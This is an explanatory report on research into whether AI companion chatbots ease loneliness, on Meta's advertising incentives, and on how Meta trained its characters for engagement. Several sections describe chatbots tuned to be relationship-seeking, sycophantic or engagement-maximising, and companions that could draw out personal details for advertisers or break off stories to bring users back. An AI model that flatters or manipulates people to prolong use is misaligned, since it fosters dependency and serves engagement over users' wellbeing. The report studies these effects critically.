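AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another worker, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It fell by 3 points with YouTube, which could be chance, and rose by 5 among people who did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one, because about half the recruits failed a check on the instructions, but the results held when the researchers included them. The human partner was also a stranger communicating by text, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend.

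In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave one language model three different sets of instructions and assigned 1,381 people among the resulting chatbots. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot that would only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar didn't reduce it. The companion's advantage over the third chatbot was half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and people felt far more "heard" by the companion than by either of the others. This is good causal evidence that a warm manner relieves loneliness, at least for the few minutes before the questionnaire. It also gives some reason to think that engagement reflects a chatbot's value to users, since a developer who makes a chatbot warmer may make it both more comforting and more popular.

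The relief doesn't seem to build up over time. The 314 people who completed a week of daily 15-minute chats were on average 5.9 points less lonely after a chat than before it. But loneliness also fell from day to day in a control group that only answered the questions, so the chatbot probably didn't cause the gradual decline. The claim in the abstract changed from "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week" in the working paper to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use" in the *Journal of Consumer Research* version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026).

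A trial at the University of British Columbia tested for a more lasting change by measuring loneliness before the study and again on day 15. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to text a random fellow student every day for two weeks, to chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or to write a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% in the group that texted a student and by about 2% in each of the others, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam eased students' bad moods and expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but Li suspects that the students who chatted with Sam missed the chance to give something back.

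The comparison may be biased in favour of the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

Afterwards, the students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, so for them, choosing to return went with a real benefit. But the chatbot group was more likely to continue than the journal group, although the two activities had done equally little for loneliness. The students may have been returning for the lift in mood, which is worth something but isn't the need Zuckerberg said AI friends would fill.

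### Whether more use means more value

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

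People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The associations with loneliness (0.03) and socialising (−0.05) were small. More importantly, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so someone having a bad month might have talked to it more for that reason.

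In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study, by contrast, people who sent more messages reported slightly more relief after a chat. This is also a correlation, and the two findings are compatible, since a long conversation may help on a bad evening while people who have bad evenings often may also chat more. A company that measures only time spent chatting therefore can't tell whether its chatbot is helping users or their lives are getting worse.

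A chatbot's design alone can change how long people use it. Fang and colleagues' participants spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version and 6.16 with the expressive voice, 42% more. At the same level of use, the voice group was slightly less lonely than the text group, but this advantage faded at high levels of use. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An average across all users is therefore a poor guide to how a companion affects the people it is most likely to help or harm.

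The strongest evidence against treating engagement as value comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it either warmer and more relationship-seeking or cooler and more formal, and assigned these settings at random. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month.

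Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a distinction from research on motivation and addiction. Compared with the cooler versions, the relationship-seeking ones did not measurably improve users' emotional health (a change of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04), and the estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small effects.

Wanting and liking rose together for 45% of participants, as Zuckerberg's argument would predict, but for 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. For every 23 people who received a relationship-seeking version instead of a cooler one, one more person showed this second pattern. Kirk and colleagues call it a signal of dependency, but it consists of trends in a few ratings and is far from a clinical diagnosis. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access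 to the AI.

The trial also suggests that chatbots can create demand for AI friends. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking version finished the month nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Some of the demand a company sees in its usage figures may therefore have been created by its chatbot, rather than existing beforehand.

### Time taken from other people

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI displaces human contact by blocking more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users. One group lost access for two weeks and the other for a single day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in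 loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Mood and general well-being didn't change.

The participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week and knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have affected their answers. They also used ChatGPT mostly for work and information, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of a companion. Still, some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues their questions instead. Even an assistant that hardly anyone treated as a friend seems to have replaced some human contact, which makes "probably not" look too confident as an answer about replacement.

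The evidence that AI companions themselves displace human contact is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time in person reported lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations gives a tiny effect on well-being through lost human contact, about −0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't show whether chatbots crowded people out or filled time that was already empty. Consistent with Kirk and colleagues' result, heavy users at the first survey used chatbots more for companionship a year later.

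Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn could better test whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first, because they surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports that an increase in social chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a later loss of connection. The analysis was exploratory, and Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and that he would not call the pattern a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could be driving both chatbot use and loneliness. The study is stronger evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely.

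If chatbots do displace people, flattery may be part of the reason. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect named in its title from five preregistered studies, one of which followed people over time and included a group without AI. A friend who sometimes disagrees or is busy may seem less satisfying than a chatbot that is always agreeable and available.

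### People with few alternatives

The case for AI friends is strongest for people who have nobody else, but these trials recruited students, online workers, regular ChatGPT users and the general public. Dunn, also the senior author of the texting study, said that students have many chances to meet people and that companions could be valuable to someone more isolated, such as an elderly person.

Survey results conflict on whether lonelier people who use AI companions have higher or lower well-being. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with limited social networks who sought emotional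 support from companions. Neither result shows whether the chatbots caused the difference in well-being.

Longer studies of Replika conflict as well. In one described by PsyPost, Replika users were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months, even though the control group had access to counselling and mental health classes. The two groups had started at similar levels of loneliness, which makes this the most encouraging long-term result for companions. But researchers at Aalto University found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of similar groups. Many of the companion users they interviewed had turned to a chatbot while grieving or after a break-up, so those events may have caused the distress.

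Usage data can't resolve the disagreement. Someone may return to a companion the next night because it helped or because they still haven't contacted friends or family. To tell the difference, researchers would have to offer companions to a random half of a group of isolated people, then follow the whole group for months, asking how lonely they feel between conversations and how often they see other people. A company that already runs A/B tests could do this more easily than a university, if it were willing to judge the result by those measures instead of by how many days people use the product.

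## How do companion conversations earn advertising money?

A companion chatbot can earn advertising money even if it shows no ads. If it brings people back to an app more often, they see more of the ads elsewhere in that app. If they mention a holiday or a new baby, the company can use the remark to choose the ads they see outside the conversation. The company can also sell ad space in the conversation. Meta has told investors that its revenue depends on engagement, has announced that it uses AI conversations to target ads, and has discussed ads inside its assistant as a later possibility. Its financial results contain no figures for its AI characters, so how much they contribute to its advertising revenue is unknown.

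### Meta's revenue and what it leaves out

Advertising brought in $196.2 billion of Meta's $201.0 billion revenue in 2025, or 97.6%, the same share as in 2024 (Meta, 2026). The share was also 97.6% in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

| Period | Total revenue | Advertising revenue | Advertising's share | Change in number of ads shown | Change in average price per ad |
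|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $200.97bn | $196.18bn | 97.6% | +12% | +9% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $60.8bn | $59.4bn | 97.7% | +14% | +12% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $64.60bn | $63.06bn | 97.6% | +10% | +14% |

Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by their average price. In 2025 Meta showed 12% more ads at a 9% higher price, so its advertising revenue grew by 22% (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22). In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li attributed the rise in ads shown to more users, more engagement and changes in how many ads Meta places among posts. She attributed the rise in price to better-performing ads, a stronger economy and exchange rates. A companion could increase the number of ads shown by keeping people on the apps, and raise their price by supplying data that makes them more effective.

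Meta doesn't report how much users pay for companions or how much advertising revenue, if any, companions bring in indirectly. Its results list only advertising, other revenue from its apps, and Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and glasses. The other revenue from its apps came to $2.6 billion in 2025. Users can't have paid Meta more than that for companions inside those apps, and they almost certainly paid far less, because the figure also includes businesses' payments for WhatsApp messages. The results don't provide a similar limit for any advertising revenue that companions brought in indirectly.

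The usage figures are for Meta AI, the general assistant. It had more than a billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that its daily users had risen by 60% since Meta rebuilt it around a new model. In October he said that the time each person spent with it had doubled since April, according to an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the earnings call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). These figures include people who ask the assistant for a recipe, so they are a poor guide to how many people keep up a relationship with a character.

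### More time on the apps

Li told investors in July that two things drive Meta's revenue: its ability to provide engaging experiences and "our effectiveness at monetizing that engagement over time". She also reported that people were spending more time on Instagram and more time watching video on Facebook, and that one improvement to the ranking of short videos had raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. This is direct evidence that Meta's management connects revenue to engagement as a product metric, but it concerns feeds of posts and videos, and Li did not extend the claim to chatbots.

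Zuckerberg had come closer to doing so the year before. On Meta's earnings call in April 2025, he said he saw a large opportunity in showing product recommendations or ads in Meta AI and in selling a premium version. But he expected to focus on reaching more people and deepening their engagement for at least another year before building the business. During that period, then, Meta was judging its assistant mainly by how much people used it. This fits the company's general habits. Its January 2026 results listed, among other risks, its emphasis on growth, engagement and user experience "over short-term financial results".

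A company that puts engagement before revenue has a reason not to drive users away. But while its engineers are deciding how a chatbot behaves, which can take years, they also have to judge success mainly by how much people use it. Subscription start-ups often begin the same way, so the "engagement first" remark shows an order of priorities but does not establish that advertising caused it.

The claim that companions increase the time people spend around ads is an inference. A conversation can bring someone to Instagram who then stays to look at the feed, but it can also replace time on the feed. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's statement that Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its apps. If the amount is $300 and the user spends an hour a day among ads, Meta earns about 82 cents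 per hour. If the user spends one of those hours sending 40 messages to a companion instead, Meta loses about two cents of advertising per message, ten times the $0.002 that a message earned from chat ads in the earlier worked example. If only a tenth of the hour would have gone to the feed, the loss falls to about 0.2 cents per message, and chat ads at that rate would just make up for it.

An ad-free companion therefore covers its costs through extra time only if it attracts people who would otherwise have been away from the platform's feed. The woman who writes at one in the morning is one example, because she would otherwise have been asleep or trying to sleep. A start-up with no feed has no ad revenue there to lose, which partly offsets an incumbent platform's advantage in being able to use conversations for ads elsewhere.

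Advertising revenue also depends on which app people use. Zuckerberg said in July that people use Meta AI more on WhatsApp than anywhere else. Meta was still introducing ads there, in Status, a section for temporary posts that is separate from private messages. Someone who opens WhatsApp to talk to an AI and then closes it may see no ads. Time spent in those conversations is worth little to Meta until it shows more ads on WhatsApp or finds another way to charge.

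### Conversations that choose ads elsewhere

The best-documented connection between Meta's chatbots and its advertising is that Meta uses what people tell the chatbots to choose which ads to show them. On October 1, 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's interactions with its generative AI features to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps. Its example was a person who chats with Meta AI about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The change applied in most of the world but at first excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users could adjust their ad preferences, but they couldn't opt out without giving up the AI features.

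Meta also said that it would not show people ads based on conversations about their religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Much of what people confide in a companion falls outside that list. The sleeplessness mentioned by the woman talking at one in the morning is arguably a health matter, so Meta shouldn't use it to show her mattress ads. Her loneliness is harder to classify, and a wish to visit her sister would be a travel plan, which the list doesn't cover.

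The announcement covered generative AI features in general, which would ordinarily include the characters, though the hiking example involved the assistant. Meta has not published how much either kind of conversation adds to the price of an ad. Li reported in July that new models of users' behaviour, combined with changes in how Meta ranks ads, had increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%. She attributed the gains to analysing people's activity on ads and ordinary posts, and did not mention AI conversations. The figures show how much Meta can gain from understanding users better, but it is only a reasonable guess that conversations help in the same way.

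There are grounds for the guess. A chatbot's user may simply mention a plan to move house, which a recommendation system would have to infer from clicks and pauses. Zuckerberg said in July that, to serve people well, a personal AI should have a clear model of "everything that is going on in the person's life". He was not talking about ads, but an advertiser would pay for much of the same knowledge, and Li said on the same call that Meta was building models to recommend posts and ads at the same time. The Facebook experiment with mismatched ads suggests that better-matched ads may also help keep people on the apps.

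If data were the main source of profit, a company would care less about how long a conversation lasts than about what the user reveals. A hundred messages of role-play with a vampire may give no clue to which car the user will buy, while a single question about weekend plans might lead to a sale. The company would then have a financial reason to build a companion that is curious, remembers details and steers the talk towards ordinary life. Many people would like such a companion, since a good friend has the same habits, but they can't tell a question asked to keep them company from one that happens to be useful to advertisers. Nothing that Zuckerberg or Li told investors in July suggests that Meta trains its chatbots to draw out such details, so this remains a possible effect of the incentive.

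In the second quarter of 2026, Meta introduced an incognito mode on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app, which Zuckerberg described as allowing conversations that "even Meta can't see". Because Meta can't read these conversations, it can't use them to choose ads, and their data value (*d* in the earlier formula) is zero. Meta had also said in its 2025 announcement that it would not use WhatsApp conversations to personalise its other apps unless the user had linked the accounts. This is a substantial exception because WhatsApp is important to Meta AI. Meta may have decided that people will use an AI more if they trust its privacy, and that the extra use is worth more than the data.

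### Paid plans, sales fees and ads in Meta AI

Meta began charging for AI in 2026, starting with subscriptions and sales fees. By the July call it had launched Meta One, a subscription that adds tools and AI features across its apps, and Zuckerberg said that more tiers and prices would follow as demand grew. On September 8 it released Muse in the United States and Canada. Muse is a personal agent that browses the web, sends emails and books travel, so it is closer to a task assistant than to a companion. Osmonbekov reports that more than 10 million people had set it up by October 21, and about a quarter of them used it daily.

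Most people will use Muse for free. Meta plans to charge merchants a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, and to charge users who want a more advanced model or more computing. Businesses can also subscribe. According to 东方财富网's translation of the October call, users can connect Muse to Meta's other apps to better personalise their content and ads. Muse can therefore support Meta's advertising business even though its own revenue comes from other sources.

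Nothing said on either 2026 call suggests that ads inside Meta AI had become a business. In July, Li named Threads and WhatsApp Status as newer places where Meta was adding ads. Neither she nor Zuckerberg mentioned ads in the assistant, and they didn't discuss the characters at all. In October, Zuckerberg listed the ways Muse would make money and did not include ads in the conversation. Meta could be running tests that it considers too small to mention to investors. Advertising in chats with the characters is an inference from what Meta could do, because even the 2025 remark about recommendations and ads was about the assistant.

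The sales fee rewards different behaviour from an ad. The average purchase through Muse is more than $200. If the fee were 2%, a figure invented for illustration, a $200 purchase would earn Meta $4, as much as 2,000 messages at $0.002 of advertising each. A long conversation that ends without a purchase would earn nothing and cost money to compute. A company that relies on such fees wants users to trust its chatbot's shopping advice, and has little reason to keep them talking late into the night. Zuckerberg described the fee for Muse only. Extending it to companions would replace the worry about prolonged conversations with one about sales pressure, because a character whom a user has confided in for months might be very persuasive about what to buy.

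Subscriptions and fees have barely changed where Meta's money comes from. Non-advertising revenue from its apps grew by 59% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 but still made up only about 1.7% of the total. Muse uses a great deal of computing. Zuckerberg hopes to make it ten times as efficient within a year, and said that cash from the main business would pay for its growth until then. But Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, describes him as wanting to earn money from Muse sooner, and attributes the urgency to its costs. Advertising can thus fund an ad-free AI product while the product loses money. The same could be true of the characters, which also use computing and for which Meta reports no separate revenue.

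### The market for ads inside chatbots

Smaller companies have no advertising business to pay for their companions. Rijo cites an estimate by Deepsee.io, a firm that assesses the quality of advertising space, that fewer than 5% of companion users subscribe. If 100 users each send 600 messages a month, computing costs $60 at the earlier rate of $0.001 a reply. Five subscribers paying $10 each would bring in only $50. Showing the other 95 users ads worth $0.002 a message would bring in another $114. Real companies can limit free use or charge more, but having so few subscribers gives them a reason to consider ads.

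A chatbot developer can sell ads without a sales team by adding an ad network's software and getting paid for the ads the network finds, much as makers of free mobile games do. Kontext, which raised $10 million in April 2025, places ads in generative AI apps based on the topic of the conversation. In December 2025, PubMatic, which runs automated ad auctions, let its buyers bid for Kontext's placements. Taboola, an advertising company, opened its DeeperDive engine to outside chatbot developers in June 2026.

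Advertising in companion chats is still a small market compared with other AI advertising. The research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to ads next to AI content, such as search summaries, rather than inside chats. Companion apps compete with assistants such as ChatGPT for the rest. Character.AI has also sold ads, but being well known does not guarantee that advertisers will pay much to appear in conversations with fictional partners.

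Consumer payments are also small by the standards of an incumbent platform. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps earning revenue in mid-2025. Rijo reports that people spent $82 million on such apps in the first half of that year, 64% more than a year before, and that the top tenth of apps took 89% of the category's revenue. In 2025, Meta earned $82 million from advertising in under four hours of an average day. Even taking over the entire paid companion market would hardly change its finances. A small rise in the use of its main apps would be worth much more, which is a reason to expect Meta to value companions chiefly for their effect on the rest of its business.

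### What advertisers will not appear beside

Advertising can also restrain a companion chatbot. Advertisers judge brand suitability, meaning whether their ads may appear beside particular content, and many avoid content about sex or distress. A bank, for example, doesn't want its logo under an erotic scene or a message about self-harm. Conversations that advertisers reject cost as much to compute as any others but earn less.

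Suppose a company could raise use of its companion from 600 to 700 messages a month by making it more sexual, but advertisers would then refuse to appear beside a quarter of the messages. The figures are invented, and the example uses the earlier prices, with computing at $0.001 a reply.

| How the company earns money | Monthly profit per user, milder version | Monthly profit per user, more sexual version |
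|---|---|---|
| Ads inside the chat, $0.002 per acceptable message | $0.60 | $0.35 |
| Chat data used for ads elsewhere, $0.002 per message | $0.60 | $0.70 |
| Payment per message, $0.01 | $5.40 | $6.30 |

When the chat carries ads, the more sexual version stops being worthwhile once advertisers refuse about 7% of its messages. A company that charges users directly has no such reason to limit sexual content. The growth of apps that sell romance and sex fits this explanation. Rijo reports that 214 romantic and adult apps took in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, about twice what all companion apps had earned from consumers a year earlier. But this is weak evidence for the effect of advertisers, since people may be more willing to pay for sexual content than for other conversation.

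This restraint disappears when the ads appear outside the conversation. Meta might use a chat to choose an ad for boots, but the ad appears among friends' holiday photos, and the bootmaker does not need to know what else the user and the chatbot discussed. As long as Meta keeps its chats free of ads, its advertisers have little reason to inspect them unless a scandal draws their attention. Moving ads into the chats might give Meta a stronger reason to prolong them, but it might also make the characters milder. Meta's exclusion of some topics from ad targeting has a slight effect in the same direction, because a conversation about illness is worth less to it than one about hobbies.

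Independent apps often escape the restraint because advertisers don't know where their ads are going. Before bidding, automated buyers sort mobile apps by age rating and app identifier. The developer supplies both, so an advertiser that tries to avoid sexual chatbots could still end up paying for one. Deepsee.io examined 4,346 companion apps and found that 60% had ratings that made them accessible to minors. On Apple's store, 1,058 had the 4+ rating, which is meant for apps with no objectionable content. Of 306 apps on both Apple's and Google's stores, 106 were rated 17+ on Apple's but were accessible to minors on Google's. One "girlfriend" app used an identifier that belonged to a QR-code scanner.

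Deepsee.io sells this kind of scrutiny, so it has an interest in alarming advertisers, but the mismatched ratings are easy to check. They suggest that concerns about brand suitability restrain a large, closely watched platform more than an obscure app. Advertisers on Meta at least know who runs the service and whom to complain to.

Advertisers' caution may also do little for users who are in distress. When a conversation turns dark, the company's cheapest response is to withhold the ad, losing a fraction of a cent, and leave the chatbot as it is. If such conversations become common enough, the company could train the companion to change the subject. That would satisfy advertisers, but it might leave a woman using the app at one in the morning feeling that even the app would rather talk about something else. Advertisers would accept a reply that encourages her to go to bed as readily as one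 that keeps her chatting, but the second leaves room for more ads.

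## How did Meta train its characters to be more engaging?

Meta's earnings calls show that its managers value engagement. In March 2026, a team at the company described how it tried to make its chatbot characters more engaging in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The team aimed to improve "engagement breadth and depth", which are roughly how often people use the characters and how much. Users make and share these characters with a Meta tool called AI Studio, and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built 15 versions of the model behind the characters, starting from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model. It built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

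Meta disclosed more about its training than companies usually do. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which infers the habits of companion chatbots from real transcripts, notes that platforms rarely reveal what they reward in training, and that a disclosed reward is often a poor predictor of how the released chatbot behaves. Meta's paper is therefore better evidence of what the company trained for than of how its characters behaved with users.

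### One turn of the cycle

An engagement metric describes what many thousands of people did over a week, so a training algorithm can't use it to determine which words of a reply to change. Nie and colleagues compare the problem to climbing a mountain whose shape they don't know, where each step is a new version of the model. They sample the ground nearby, estimate which way is up, take a moderate step and look again.

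To build its sample, Meta takes users' conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates. It then adjusts the mix so that no single character supplies more than 3% of the sample and at least 10% consists of opening exchanges, since many people decide whether to stay based on first impressions. The team also balances short and long conversations, to serve newcomers and to support what it calls "power user retention".

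Trained annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and Meta asked them to choose the more engaging of two replies rather than the more helpful one. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Some chatted with the characters live and judged each turn. In separate sessions, annotators mildly provoked the characters to see whether they would stay in role.

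Meta used these choices to train a reward model by the Bradley–Terry method. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply)

Here σ is the earlier formula that turns a gap in scores into a predicted chance of preference.

If the model scores the chosen reply 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap of 0.8 means it gave the annotator's choice a 69% chance, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 31% and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the pairs, so it corrects confident mistakes most strongly. Meta discarded some pairs in which the replies differed greatly in length or number of emojis, because otherwise the model might learn only that annotators like long replies.

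The resulting reward models often mispredicted annotators' preferences. The last one for which Nie and colleagues report accuracy agreed with annotators on 75% of pairs from stored conversations and 65% of pairs from live ones. Earlier models did much worse on batches collected after their training, with 50–55% on live chats, where guessing would score 50%. Annotators also disagreed with one another. When three of them judged each pair, training improved the model's accuracy by about four percentage points on the pairs where all three agreed, but hardly at all against a single annotator's verdict. The model had learned the tastes that annotators share, so users with unusual tastes have little influence on it.

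Meta trained another set of models on user signals to predict whether, after a given reply, the user would write again within ten minutes, react with a heart, tap thumbs up or thumbs down, or send written feedback. Nie and colleagues ended up using only the models that predicted continued chatting and thumbs up, and only to help choose examples for the next stage.

That stage, called rejection sampling, turns users' conversations into new training examples. A model writes several replies to the same message, a reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best if it clears a threshold. If four replies scored −0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 and the threshold were 0.8, only the last would be kept. Meta also generated candidate replies with a 405-billion-parameter model that it didn't release to users. It then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on the selected replies, along with safety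 examples, image requests and general material from Llama's training. A short further round of training on pairs of better and worse replies fixed urgent safety and style problems.

Meta made its characters more engaging mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of replies to a stored conversation, and the reward model scores them. Under GRPO, the algorithm Meta settled on, a reply becomes more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm favours the last reply and discourages the first two. It caps how far one update can change a reply's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference version. But the reference is a running average of earlier checkpoints, so it changes as the model does. The penalty therefore slows the model's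 drift towards higher-scoring replies but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go.

The training scores one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed, so it can't directly reward a tactic that takes days to work, such as breaking off a story so that the user returns for the ending. A version that happened to use such a tactic could still do well in the A/B test that ended each cycle. After automated checks and a review by people trying to provoke unsafe replies, Meta typically served the new version to a random 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, and compared the two groups for seven days.

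### Days active and messages sent

Breadth is the average share of days on which a person used the characters. For a test with n people in a group:

breadth = (1/n) × sum over all n people of (days on which the person engaged ÷ days in the test)

Someone who writes every night of the week adds 1 to the sum, someone who writes once adds 1/7, and someone who never writes adds nothing but still counts in n.

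Depth leaves out the people who never wrote. Let S be a person's total engagement over the week, for which the paper's appendix gives messages sent as an example, and let A be 1 if S is above zero and 0 otherwise:

depth = sum of S ÷ sum of A

The lift that Meta reports for either measure is 100 × (value for the new version ÷ value for the current version − 1).

Depth is averaged only over people who engaged, so it can rise when people leave. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 people. With the current version, 300 regulars write on five days and send 30 messages each, 200 occasional users write on one day and send five each, and the other 500 never write. The table compares three possible new versions, also using invented numbers.

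| Version | Breadth | Depth | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0.243 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Puts off all the occasional users | 0.214 (−12%) | 30 (+50%) | 9,000 |
| Attracts 100 more occasional users | 0.257 (+6%) | 17.5 (−12.5%) | 10,500 |
| Puts off the occasional users, while regulars write on six days and send 36 messages | 0.257 (+6%) | 36 (+80%) | 10,800 |

The version that puts off occasional users has 50% higher depth, even though nobody sends it more messages. The version that wins new users has lower depth. Comparing breadth shows that both results are misleading, but breadth is the same for the last two versions, although one has 600 users and the other has 300 who use it more heavily. On Meta's two measures, the version with 300 users is the better product.

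Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but the new version influences who chooses to write, so the people who write in each group aren't comparable. Meta could settle this by also publishing the share of people who wrote at all. Nie and colleagues don't give that share, so some of their gains in depth may have come from a change in who was using the characters.

### Gains after launch

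The lifts below come from the paper's appendix, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns show how often the reward model rated the new version's replies higher than the old version's, on messages from users and on messages from Meta's internal testers.

| Version and date | Breadth lift, % | Depth lift, % | Reward-model win rate, users | Reward-model win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
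| 8, Aug 2024 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9, Sep 2024 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10, Sep 2024 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11, Oct 2024 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12, Nov 2024 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13, Jan 2025 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
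| 14, Feb 2025 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15, Mar 2025 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that six of the eight versions increased both the breadth and depth of engagement. Version 8 increased depth but reduced breadth, and version 12 did the opposite. Both gains were statistically significant for versions 10, 11, 13 and 14. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

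If each version's lift is relative to the one before it, the eight depth lifts compound to about 74% and the breadth lifts to about 21%. These totals are rough at best, because some of version 13's gain may only have made up for version 12's loss, and people may write more for a week because a character seems new. The paper also gives no absolute figures. A 19.4% gain means about one extra message a week for someone who had been sending five, and 39 extra for someone who had been sending 200.

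Part of the gain came from pictures rather than more engaging conversation. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, and version 10 let characters send them unasked. Nie and colleagues attribute a 1.7% breadth lift to the first feature and a 2.1% lift to the second together with other improvements. These figures account for nearly all of each version's breadth lift.

Two narrower experiments better isolate the effect of training. In one, the team trained the same starting model on either recent user messages or messages sent to earlier versions. Training on the recent messages produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. In the other, training with GRPO produced 1.5% more breadth than the team's previous algorithm, using the same starting model and data. Both experiments were randomised comparisons on real users, and the recent-messages result in particular is strong evidence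 that a technical choice in training can change how much people talk to a companion.

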